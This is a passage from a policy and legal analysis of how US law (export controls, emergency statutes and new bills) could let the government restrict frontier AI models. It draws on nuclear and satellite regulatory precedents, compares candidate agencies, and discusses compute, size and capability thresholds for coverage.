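The bill would leave some of the dispute over the June letter unresolved. It applies only to items already subject to the EAR, so Commerce would still have to show that a model is subject to them. It sets no test for which models are dangerous. It amends ten sections of ECRA but not section 4817, so the emerging-technology power would still cover only exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. To restrict anything else, Commerce would have to rely on the Act's general powers.

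Mayer Brown reads the bill as a judgement by lawmakers that BIS needs new authority to regulate remote access. Courts usually treat unenacted bills as poor evidence of what an existing statute means, since one chamber cannot legislate alone and members sometimes legislate only to remove doubt. The agency's own conduct is better evidence. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS advocated for the bill, apparently on the premise that it needed a change in the statute. That advocacy would make it awkward for Commerce to claim that it already had the power.

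### A rule for named countries and an order for the whole world

Lutnick's second ground was section 744.22 of the EAR, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. It covers Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and the countries that face the tightest American controls, such as Iran, North Korea and Cuba. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that an item is going to a military intelligence body of one of these countries, such as Russia's GRU, or to a "military-intelligence end use" there. The bureau normally denies the licence.

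Paragraph (b) lets BIS require a licence even if the exporter has no such knowledge. BIS must find "an unacceptable risk" that the item will go, or be diverted, to one of those users or uses. It can then notify the exporter individually, without seeking public comment, even if the item is not on the control list. This is a much simpler authority for a fast, private letter than section 4817.

The definition of "military-intelligence end use" covers only the development, production, operation or maintenance of weapons and other listed military items in support of a military intelligence body. Using an AI model to spy on a civilian network might not qualify. The rule also covers military-intelligence users, whatever they do with the item, and the government would do better to rely on that provision.

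The order's geographic scope is harder to justify, because it covered every foreign person while the rule is about the military intelligence services of particular countries. The government's best argument relies on the word "diversion", since paragraph (b) does not say that the restricted export must itself go to a named country. A Chinese service could open an account through a company in Singapore or use a server in Germany to disguise its location. If Anthropic could not tell who its users were, officials could argue that every foreign account carried some risk. The administration's claim that a foreign organisation with Chinese ties had already obtained Mythos access gave this argument some factual support.

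But paragraph (b) is about "specific exports", and a requirement for all exports to all foreign persons is specific only about the product. If a theoretical chance of diversion is enough, the list of countries no longer limits anything, because a spy can pose as a customer from anywhere. The case for covering foreign employees at Anthropic's own offices is weaker still, because the company knows who they are. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the two models made possible. Mayer Brown does accept that the reported hacking abilities gave the finding of risk a factual basis.

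Commerce has a narrower option that largely avoids the question of remote access. ECRA lets it control what "U.S. persons" do for certain foreign programmes, which can include providing a service even when nothing is exported. In its 2009 opinion, BIS warned cloud companies that they could not knowingly help foreign missile programmes, even though their service was otherwise outside the EAR. BIS extended these controls to support for foreign military intelligence in January 2021. Congress widened the power in December 2022 to cover specific foreign military, security and intelligence services, and BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) proposed using more of that power.

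An order under section 744.22 could have required Anthropic to refuse service to named bodies and investigate suspicious accounts, but it could not have banned all foreigners. Officials who thought the jailbreak was dangerous whoever used it would have found such an order too weak, but theirs would have been a concern about the model in general, which section 744.22 is not meant to address.

### Two ways to publish a control on models

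In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which contained the first published control on model weights. The control covered models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations. It exempted weights the developer had published and eased transfers to many companies from close allies. BIS gave exporters until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. That month, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

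BIS took another 18 months to remove it formally. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the November 2026 chip rule rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule, including 4E091. In June the regulations still contained a published but dormant entry for the weights of advanced models, which has now been removed. Unless a model's weights fit some other entry, they fall into EAR99, and a company can send them to most countries without a licence.

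A developer could have used its own records to check, before training ended, whether a model would cross the Diffusion Rule's threshold. But the amount of computing used in training is a poor guide to whether a model can hack a bank, and developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with less computing. The rule also would not have stopped foreign customers from using Fable 5, because it controlled copies of the weights and Anthropic was not sending any to its users.

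A quicker option is the temporary classification 0Y521, in which the Y stands for the letter of the product's category. BIS created it in 2012 for items not yet on the control list that would give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that warrant control for foreign policy reasons. With the agreement of the Defense and State departments, BIS publishes a description of the item, and exporters then need a licence for every country except Canada. The classification lasts a year. BIS can extend it twice, a year at a time, if the government has proposed an international control. It can extend it further if the Under Secretary in charge of BIS finds that national security requires it.

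In January 2020, BIS used 0Y521 to control AI software for training neural networks to recognise objects in satellite images. The rule took effect the day BIS published it, and the public then had 60 days to comment. This shows that Commerce can act both quickly and publicly. Mayer Brown suggests the same approach for frontier models, so that all developers know which technical thresholds concern the government.

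Writing a public 0Y521 entry would not have been easy in June. Someone would have had to define the dangerous ability precisely enough for a company to test its model for it, and officials had only about a day between Amazon's warning and the order. A loose definition could have caught ordinary coding assistants. But Commerce kept its letter in force for 18 days and could have started work on an entry in that time. An entry would also have applied to any other developer whose model met the description. Remote access would have remained a problem, because 0Y521 controls exports too.

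### A public number for chips

The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips is more precise than anything Commerce has published about models. BIS released it on 15 November, and it took effect four days later. Comments are due by 19 January 2027.

The rule requires a licence to export advanced chips or servers containing them, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if the supplier knows they are for a data centre that provides more than "12,000,000 aggregate TPP" of computing power to companies from China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo. A company counts as being from one of these countries if it has its headquarters or ultimate parent there.

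Total processing performance (TPP) is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is around 15,800. Aggregate TPP is the total for all the chips, so the threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, far fewer than a company would use to train a frontier model. WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low, since the Diffusion Rule let companies export more than twice that amount without a licence because it counted as a small order.

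The rule covers some obvious ways to evade it. BIS counts the computing power of linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a Chinese customer's work between buildings. The rule also covers customers outside the restricted countries that train models for companies inside those countries or provide models to them, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If a data centre will not give a supplier enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

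The rule's legal reasoning is also more careful than the June letter's. The rule mostly controls the hardware, which unquestionably crosses a border, and makes the licence depend on who will use that hardware. If an operator abroad later starts renting the chips to a Chinese company, BIS treats that change as a new "transfer (in-country)". The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the rule narrows the 2009 and 2014 opinions without rejecting them altogether. WilmerHale still doubts that ECRA supports every part of the rule, given that the Remote Access Security Act has not become law.

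Commerce cannot simply copy this approach for models. BIS can attach conditions to a chip in a Malaysian data centre because the chip has been exported, but Claude or GPT running on servers in Virginia has not been exported. Chips are also easier to measure. An engineer can read a chip's TPP off a specification sheet, but nobody has an equally simple measure of how well a model can hack. Training compute is a simple but indirect measure, and tests of cyber ability are more relevant but quickly go out of date.

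Even so, the procedure could carry over. Companies can read the chip rule, calculate where they stand, plan for a deadline and object to the number. The rule took effect before the comment period, so BIS could still act quickly. But BIS also kept some discretion by adding a new is-informed power for individual companies. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) unusually states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement within the government.

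### Emergency statutes

*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) mentions the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) as another possible authority. This 1977 law lets the president block transactions involving property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, after declaring a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. Unlike ECRA, it does not require an export. Banning the sale of model access to particular foreign companies would be a fairly ordinary use of IEEPA, similar to financial sanctions.

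In February 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The decision does not affect the power to block transactions, which the statute grants explicitly. But some of the justices in the majority also wanted clear authorisation from Congress for a power as large as imposing tariffs, and they might want the same for a president who used IEEPA to control the AI industry.

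The exemption for informational materials is a more immediate obstacle. In 2020 federal judges relied on it when they blocked the first Trump administration's attempt to restrict TikTok under IEEPA. AI companies would argue that it also covers a chatbot's answers, though these are not obviously the same as videos that users share with each other. IEEPA also doesn't give the president general power over what American companies sell to Americans.

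The Defense Production Act of 1950 applies to domestic business, but Congress wrote it mainly to get things made. It lets the president put government orders ahead of others, allocate scarce materials and services, and collect information from industry. The Biden administration used the information power in 2023 to make developers report on large training runs. A president could use it again to require test results, or demand priority access to a model for the government's own defence work. To order a company to withdraw a model, officials would have to justify the order as allocating something scarce, but the danger in June was that too many people could use Fable 5.

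## How Congress and agencies shared the work in earlier technology laws

A restriction that also binds American users would probably need a new act of Congress. Three earlier laws are useful precedents. Congress put nuclear technology under a special commission in 1946, required licenses for private earth-imaging satellites in 1992, and removed communications satellites from the Commerce Department's export control in 1998. Each time, Congress had to decide how much to write into the statute and how much to leave to officials.

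### Nuclear energy

In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the U.S. Congress took nuclear technology almost entirely out of private hands. The government took ownership of all fissionable material, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium, and of nearly every plant that could make it. A new five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission ran the system. Apart from some research and medical uses, nobody could build or use a nuclear device without a licence from the commission.

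Lawmakers wrote the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 within a year of Hiroshima. They knew they could foresee little, and they conceded in the first section that any legislation on the subject would "necessarily be subject to revision from time to time". They therefore defined some limits in terms of danger and let the Atomic Energy Commission set the figures. For example, a university could keep its own production plant for research if the Commission judged that the plant could not make enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time. Lawmakers also named plutonium and uranium-235 as fissionable but let the Commission add other materials that could release a lot of energy through a chain reaction.

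The Commission could not license a new civilian use by itself. It first had to report on the use's likely social, political, economic and international effects to the president, who sent the report to Congress with his recommendations. The Commission then had to wait until Congress had been in session for 90 days before issuing a licence, which gave lawmakers time to pass a law against the use.

Congress controlled information just as strictly. "Restricted data" covered everything about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material and generating nuclear power, except what the Commission cleared for publication. This information was secret by default, whereas officials usually have to decide to classify a document. A private physicist's calculation could be secret as soon as she wrote it down, and lawyers came to call such information "born secret". The U.S. Code's *Control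 of Information* provisions required the Commission to keep reviewing this data to see what it could release without undue risk.

The government tested this kind of secrecy in 1979, when it obtained an injunction against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Officials dropped the case about six months later, after other publications had printed similar information.

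By the early 1950s, companies wanted to build nuclear power stations, but government ownership prevented them. The U.S. Congress (1954) passed a new act that let private firms own and run reactors under licence. It wrote much of the procedure into the statute, including construction permits, the terms of licences, how the Atomic Energy Commission could change or revoke them, hearings and judicial review. But it left the safety standards to the Commission, under a very general duty to protect the public.

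In 1956 the Commission used that discretion to issue a permit for an experimental reactor near Detroit, even though its own safety advisory committee doubted that the company had enough evidence of the reactor's safety. The Commission also withheld the committee's report. Congress responded the next year by writing the committee into the statute and requiring it to publish its reports on power reactors. Labour unions challenged the permit, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 1961. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, without injuring anyone.

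The Atomic Energy Commission both regulated and promoted nuclear power, and critics doubted that it could judge reactors impartially. In 1974 Congress gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and moved research and weapons work to an agency that later became part of the Energy Department.

### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress created a joint committee, with nine members from each chamber, to oversee the Atomic Energy Commission. The committee handled every bill on atomic energy and, unusually for a joint committee, could send legislation to both floors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*. The law required the Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and Congress extended that requirement to the Defense Department in 1954. The committee averaged about 20 staff, while a 1946 law allowed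 most other committees four professionals and six clerks.

Access to secrets gave the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy much of its power. Senator Stuart Symington had served on the Armed Services Committee for eighteen years without learning how many atomic weapons the military had or where it kept them. He found out only after he joined the joint committee in 1971. A similar committee for AI could see classified test results and question officials about them in detail, which is hard to do now that oversight of AI is split among several committees.

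But the joint committee grew close to the agency it oversaw. Its members wanted to expand nuclear power, and in the early years they generally defended the Commission against critics elsewhere in Congress. In 1960, one member, Representative Craig Hosmer, complained of a "shadowy and blurred understanding" of which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the Commission. Other lawmakers often lacked the information to challenge either.

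A new committee would not necessarily become as powerful as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The Congressional Research Service notes that the joint committee was fairly passive until late 1949 and gained much of its influence through personalities and circumstances. From 1951, the Atomic Energy Commission had to submit certain decisions to the committee and wait, and Congress could block some of them without passing a law. The Supreme Court ended that blocking power in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), six years after Congress had abolished the committee. Congress can still require a waiting period, but it must pass an ordinary law to block a decision.

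Congress could borrow the licensing procedure in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 for AI models more easily than the government ownership and secrecy in the 1946 act. Fissionable material is rare, hard to make without large plants, and easy for inspectors to weigh, but anyone who has a model's weights can copy them onto a disk. In 1946 the government already owned the main plants and most of the secrets, whereas private companies own the frontier models and much of the research behind them is public. Under a licensing system, however, officials would have less time to review a model than a reactor. A reactor takes years to build, so they can review the design before construction and the plant before it starts up, while AI developers release new frontier models every few months.

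### Commercial communications satellites

The State Department licenses arms exports based on the US Munitions List, under a system that is separate from Commerce's and stricter. Communications satellites were on that list for years. Presidents moved them to Commerce's control in stages, and President Clinton completed the transfer in 1996.

In February of that year, a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral crashed just after launch. Engineers from Loral and another American manufacturer, Hughes, helped review the Chinese investigation without a State Department licence. Rockets and ballistic missiles share much of their technology, so many in Congress feared that the engineers had helped China improve its missiles.

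Congress responded in the defence act for fiscal 1999, which became law in October 1998. It ordered commercial satellites and related items back onto the munitions list from March 1999. The State Department could still approve a particular sale, but only Congress could take a common part or an ordinary television satellite off the list. The government dealt with the original incident through ordinary enforcement. Loral settled for $20 million in 2002, and Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled for $32 million in 2003.

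American satellite manufacturers lost market share after 1999, but the size of the loss depends on the measure. Their share of world satellite exports fell from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005, according to one widely quoted set of figures. Another set shows their share of commercial satellite manufacturing falling from 83% before 1999 to about 50% several years later.

The most direct evidence is an industry survey that the Air Force Research Laboratory and the Commerce Department published in 2007. Companies, which had an interest in looser rules, estimated that the controls had cost them about $2.35 billion in foreign sales between 2003 and 2006, and that compliance cost around $49 million a year. The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group, later estimated that manufacturers had lost $21 billion in revenue from 1999 to 2009, a yearly rate more than three times the survey's.

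Other things besides the controls changed in those years. The telecommunications crash after 2000 cut orders, and European manufacturers merged into larger rivals with government support. Operators around the world ordered only about 20 large communications satellites in a typical year, so a few contracts could shift market shares considerably. American firms had also won back some of the lost business before Congress relaxed the rules. But the European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space advertised satellites free of controlled American parts and sold them to Chinese customers, which is good evidence that the rules sent at least some business abroad.

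The controls probably cost American firms sales, but the raw fall in market share overstates the damage. The benefit is even harder to measure, because nobody can count the improvements to Chinese missiles that the controls prevented.

In 2012 the Defense and State departments told Congress that the government could safely treat most communications satellites as dual-use products. In the defence act for fiscal 2013, Congress let the president move satellites off the munitions list again, provided he first explained to lawmakers why this served national security. It kept one rule in the statute, which bars companies from sending these satellites to China, North Korea or state sponsors of terrorism, or launching them there, unless the president grants a waiver. Most of the new regulations took effect in November 2014, more than 15 years after the satellites went back on the munitions list.

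A delay of that length would do more harm with AI. The term "satellite" still covers the same products after 15 years, but a model is no longer "frontier" once developers release better ones. If Congress had ordered in 2023 that every model as capable as GPT-4 be treated as a weapon, the order would now cover models that anyone can download for free. AI customers can also switch to foreign suppliers faster, since satellites are ordered years in advance and a business can sometimes move its work to a foreign model in an afternoon.

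### Private earth-imaging satellites

In the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992, Congress left much more to officials. French and Russian organisations were already selling satellite images, and lawmakers wanted American companies to compete. They allowed companies to operate imaging satellites with a licence from the Commerce Department, which issues licences through the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA).

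The statute sets broad conditions for operators, who must protect national security, respect the United States' international obligations and make raw images of a country's territory available to its government. Commerce has 120 days to decide on an application, and a company that is turned down can demand a hearing and then go to court. Congress set no limit on how sharp the images could be. It made the Secretary of Defense responsible for deciding which conditions national security requires, and the Secretary of State responsible for deciding which conditions international obligations require.

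Commerce can also order a company to stop taking or selling images of an area during a crisis, a power known as shutter control. President Clinton announced it in a 1994 policy, and Commerce later wrote it into its regulations. The government seems never to have used it formally. When the war in Afghanistan began in October 2001, the Pentagon's mapping agency instead bought exclusive rights to the best commercial images of the area for about $1.9 million a month. The purchase avoided a court fight with news organisations, which regarded shutter control as censorship.

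In 1996 Congress wrote a more specific limit, which bars American companies from selling satellite images of Israel that are more detailed than those available from other commercial sources. Because the law tied the limit to the market instead of a fixed resolution, Congress never had to amend it as cameras improved. But the Commerce Department still had to check what the market offered. It allowed details no smaller than two metres for about two decades and lowered the figure to 0.4 metres only in 2020, years after a European company had begun selling sharper images than the two-metre limit allowed.

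Commerce extended the idea to all imaging licences that year. It had proposed a different scheme in 2019, with two categories based on risk, but companies objected strongly and the department largely rewrote it. Under the final rule, a company's obligations depend on who else can supply similar images:

- If buyers can already get substantially the same images from sources outside the American licensing system, the company faces only minimal conditions.
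- If only other American licensees offer such images, the company must also obey shutter-control orders.
- If nobody else offers them, the Defense or State Department can add temporary conditions, which normally last a year and can run to three.

In 2023 NOAA announced that it had lifted dozens of these temporary conditions. The rule therefore loosens as competitors catch up, and Congress does not have to pass a new law.

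Congress or an agency could likewise tie restrictions on AI models to availability, with the strictest conditions on abilities that no other model offers. Such a rule would have helped Anthropic in June, when its tests showed that rival models could find the same software flaws. But models are harder to compare than images, which officials can judge by the smallest object visible in each, because a model's score on a hacking test depends partly on the instructions and tools that testers give it.

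The reasoning behind the rule is also weaker for AI. If a foreign company already sells a sharp picture of an airbase, an American ban on it protects very little. But a dangerous AI ability may still spread much further when it moves from a model only specialists can run to one anyone can use by typing a question.

### Detail in the statute or discretion for the agency

The 1998 satellite provision had advantages. Congress enacted it openly, it treated every manufacturer alike, and State Department officials could not move a favoured company's product off the list. But Congress took 14 years to change it. The imaging statute lasted better because the Commerce Department could rewrite the limits itself. Such broad discretion also has drawbacks, and the unpublished June letter is an example.

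Congress could divide a bill by how quickly each part will go out of date. Rules about who decides, how much notice a company gets, how long an order lasts and where the company can appeal should last for decades, so they belong in the statute. Capability thresholds and test methods may last only months, so they belong in regulations. Export limits based on supercomputer speed similarly kept falling behind new machines.

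Congress can still control a threshold by describing the danger behind it, as it did in 1946 when it set a threshold for plants based on whether they could make enough material for a bomb. An AI statute might cover any model that would let someone without specialist training break into a hospital's network. The agency would then choose and publish the tests for that ability.

Agencies also need a reason to keep their limits current. Commerce was slow to update the Israel limit, and agencies have never publicly identified frontier models as an emerging technology under section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act. Congress could make each threshold expire after a year unless the agency publishes a new finding, with one short extension in case officials miss the date. For larger steps, such as restricting a new class of models, Congress could require a report and a waiting period, as the Atomic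 Energy Act of 1946 did. But that act's wait of 90 days with Congress in session would be far too long in an emergency.

### Which agency should lead

Each of the main candidates has some of the necessary skills, but none has all of them.

| Agency | Expertise | Clearances and staff | Conflicts of mission | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce | Export licensing and model testing | Some cleared staff; small testing centre | Promotes American exports | NIST publishes standards; BIS often keeps letters private |
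| National Security Agency | Hacking and code-breaking | Large, cleared workforce | Uses software flaws to spy | Very little |
| Homeland Security | Defending infrastructure and responding to attacks | Some cleared staff; CISA lost about a third of its workforce in 2025 | Many unrelated duties | Publishes warnings and works with companies |
| Energy | Nuclear weapons, biology and supercomputing | Many cleared scientists, mostly at contractor-run laboratories | Builds AI for science with private partners | Open science alongside secret weapons work |
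| New body | Depends on whom it hires | Must recruit and clear staff from the start | Few at first | Congress can set the rules |

The leading bills would put the Commerce Department in charge, but its job of promoting American technology is a serious drawback. Since 2025 the department has run a programme to sell packages of American AI technology abroad, so the same secretary could be trying to win a foreign customer for a model while deciding whether to restrict it. Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission over a similar conflict. Firmly separating Commerce's testers from its trade officials would help, although both would still report to the same secretary.

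The NSA knows more about hacking than any other agency and already judges which models count as covered frontier models under Executive Order 14409. It has much less expertise in biological risks. It also has a reason to keep secret the flaws a model finds, since it can no longer use a flaw against a foreign network once a company repairs it. A company would also struggle to contest an order based on the NSA's classified evidence.

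The Department of Energy could cover more of the dangers because its national laboratories employ weapons scientists and already help AI developers test their models for information about nuclear weapons. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a compulsory testing programme at the department in 2025. The main objection to giving the department this role is that it would sometimes judge companies it relies on as partners.

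The AI Kill Switch Act would give the shutdown power to the Department of Homeland Security. According to Steptoe, the secretary would also write rules on the technical means companies must keep for stopping a system, and would audit a company's compliance after an incident. This arrangement suits an attack already under way, because the department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, works with hospitals and utilities during attacks. The department has less experience judging whether an unreleased model is safe.

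Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed wants an independent AI safety agency, Crowell & Moring reported, and another proposal would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. A new body could have a single purpose and pay engineers competitive salaries. But it would have to hire people, get them security clearances and write its first rules before it could do much, which would probably take at least two years. In the meantime, Congress would need to give the power to an existing agency.

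The strongest arrangement would probably have Commerce issue the orders but require written findings from the NSA on hacking and from Energy on nuclear and biological risks. The 1992 imaging statute divides responsibility similarly. Congress would also have to say who settles disagreements. Under the 1946 act, a Military Liaison Committee could object to the Atomic Energy Commission's decisions, and the Secretary of War or the Secretary of the Navy could take the objection to the president, whose decision was final. A similar rule for AI would at least make clear who was responsible, which was very unclear in June.

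### Independence after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Congress used to protect some regulators from presidential pressure by putting them under a commission whose members the president could not fire at will. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 allowed him to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The same words protected members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

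In March 2025, President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these failings. He told them that keeping them on was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The Supreme Court ruled for him 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, so the officials who use it on his behalf must answer to him, and he must be able to dismiss them. The Court also overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect FTC members from being fired without cause.

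The decision directly concerns only the FTC, but an AI regulator would have great difficulty avoiding its effects. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that issuing binding rules, deciding cases against companies and suing them on behalf of the United States all count as executive power. An agency that could restrict a model would do at least some of these things, so the president could probably remove its members at will, even if the statute said otherwise.

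The Federal Reserve is the main exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court upheld job protection for its governors because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition" (quoted by the Congressional Research Service). Bomboy, in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (2026), describes the ruling as narrow because it rested on the administration's failure to let a governor argue her case. The Court linked the Federal Reserve to the national banks of the early republic, a history that a new AI agency would not have.

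The ruling may also affect lower-ranking officials. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the ruling's language was exceptionally broad, and the newspaper reported that the ruling could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees. The Court did not settle whether a president can directly dismiss an official appointed by a department head. That question matters to the scientists who test models, because a president who dislikes their findings might try to remove them.

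Congress still has other ways to limit an agency. The Congressional Research Service lists Senate confirmation of the agency's leaders, required procedures, quorums, and supermajority votes. If a commission had three members from the president's party and two from the other, and decisions required four votes, the majority would need at least one vote from the other party. But the president could fire both members from the other party and leave their seats empty, and the commission would then be unable to act, even in an emergency.

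The FRONTIER Act may omit one of these checks. According to Steptoe's summary, the Commerce Secretary would appoint the new Under Secretary for AI Security. Unless the bill also requires Senate confirmation, lawmakers would have no say in choosing the person who writes most of the rules.

Congress probably has more freedom in setting up a body that tests models and publishes the results but cannot give orders. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that an office created by Congress does not necessarily carry executive power, but it declined to define the boundary. A safer option is to put the testers in the legislative branch, where the Government Accountability Office already audits federal programmes for Congress. They could not restrict a model, but they could publish evidence that an order was unjustified or that officials had ignored a real danger. They would need access to unreleased models,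 and an executive agency might have to enforce that access if companies refused.

The ruling also makes a broad grant of power harder to take back. Justice Neil Gorsuch noted in his concurring opinion that a president would probably veto a bill that reduced his control over regulation, so Congress might need two-thirds of both chambers to pass it. Congress could avoid that problem by granting the power to restrict models for only a few years at a time, so that it would lapse unless both chambers voted to renew it.

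## Deciding which models the rules cover

Whichever agency gets the power to restrict models, Congress has to decide which models that power covers, or it could extend even to spam filters and chess programs. Drafters have four main tests available: the computing used in training, the developer's size, the model's measured abilities, and designation by a named official. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a survey on the law firm Cravath's website, mentions other measures, including the number of users. User numbers matter less here than in privacy or competition law, because one attacker with access to a dangerous model may be enough to cause a disaster.

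### Training compute

Training compute is the number of calculations that chips perform while a model learns, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Engineers can estimate it for a typical language model by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the individual numbers in the model weights) and by the number of tokens (the words and word fragments in the training data). Training a model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

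The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, defines a frontier model as a foundation model whose training took "computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". A foundation model learns from broad data and can do many different tasks, so an enormous weather model would not count. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stop counting after the first stage of training.

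A compute test covers every very large training run, whatever the model turns out to be good at. Its main advantage is that a developer knows before training starts whether it will exceed the threshold, because it has to book the chips months ahead. The bill makes use of this by covering anyone who has "initiated the training" of a frontier model.

The test misses capable models that took less computing to train. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which rivalled leading American models of the time on many tests. By the formula above, its main training run took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. A model can also become more capable after training, when a user gives it better tools or more time to work on a problem, but the test doesn't count the computing used at that stage.

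Developers could also game the computing threshold. They could stop a training run just below it, or build several specialist models and send each question to the right one. They could also use a large model's answers to train a smaller model, whose own computing total would be low. European Union law partly addresses this by counting the computing used to produce artificial training data.

The hardest case is a company that downloads another developer's model and trains it a little further. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses the same 10^26 figure, but it covers a developer only if "the person has used, or intends to use" that much computing power, according to the text on CounselStack. The FRONTIER Act omits those words and adds the computing power used in the original training run to that used for any later changes, so a firm that makes small changes to another developer's frontier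 model might count as having trained one. But a court could instead read the bill as requiring the firm itself to have used that much computing power.

Congress could count a modified model as new only if the modification uses more than a set fraction of the original training compute. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally set that fraction at one third, above which the company that modifies a model is treated as the provider of a new one. This protects small firms that make harmless changes, but it could miss companies that remove a model's safeguards, which can take far less than a third of the compute.

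### The developer's size

The FRONTIER Act sorts developers above the compute line into three tiers, based on their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months:

- A frontier developer has no minimum size. It must publish a report on each new frontier model it deploys and tell the government about serious safety incidents.
- A large frontier developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending. It must also publish a safety framework, pay for a yearly independent audit and register with Commerce.
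- A very large frontier developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending. It must also hire a government-licensed organisation to assess its risk controls continuously. The Canary Institute's *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026) estimates that roughly five companies are this large.

Company size is easy to check from accounts, and a size threshold can spare small firms duties they cannot afford. But size is only a rough guide to danger, because a small company with an efficient training method could build a model that hacks as well as a large company's.

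A size test can also miss well-funded companies. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, reports that an earlier discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, set a revenue threshold for frontier developers. A lab with billions from investors but no sales could have trained frontier models and had no duties under that draft. The FRONTIER Act fixed this only for its lowest tier. Its higher tiers require both revenue and spending, so a lab that spends $20 billion and sells nothing would still not need a safety framework or an audit. If it never released a model, it would have to do little beyond reporting incidents.

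Anthropic (2026) avoids that problem in its Advanced AI Framework by joining the revenue and spending thresholds with "or" instead of "and". The framework would cover companies that develop models "requiring more than 10^25 training FLOP" and either earn "more than $500 million" a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Its compute threshold is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's, but it has no tier for small developers, so a firm below both dollar thresholds would have no duties.

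Anthropic has since shared a private draft bill with members of Congress. The bill puts the framework's ideas into legislative form, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A company spokesperson gave Reuters a similar description, reported in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Anthropic would be subject to the bill's rules, so the proposal is not a way for the company to escape regulation.

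A company might try to get below a dollar threshold by moving its research into a separate firm. The FRONTIER Act guards against this by counting affiliates, but its definition appears to be mistaken. It defines an affiliate as an entity that controls, or is controlled by, another "through an intermediary". The usual wording in corporate statutes is "directly, or indirectly through one or more intermediaries". Read literally, the bill leaves out subsidiaries that a parent owns directly, which are the most common kind.

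Inflation gradually pushes smaller companies over a fixed dollar threshold, which is why Anthropic would adjust its revenue threshold for inflation. Falling training costs have the opposite effect on a spending threshold, because they let a developer build a dangerous model without spending enough to be covered.

### Measured capability

A capability test directly measures whether a model can do something dangerous. Testers might give it a copy of a company's network and see whether it can break in, or have it plan how to produce a pathogen and ask biologists to judge the plan. Such a test can catch efficient models and adapted ones, whatever they cost to train.

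Executive Order 14409 uses this approach. The White House told agencies to build "a classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models" and to determine the level at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA decides which models have reached that level, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and CISA. The test covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but is mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

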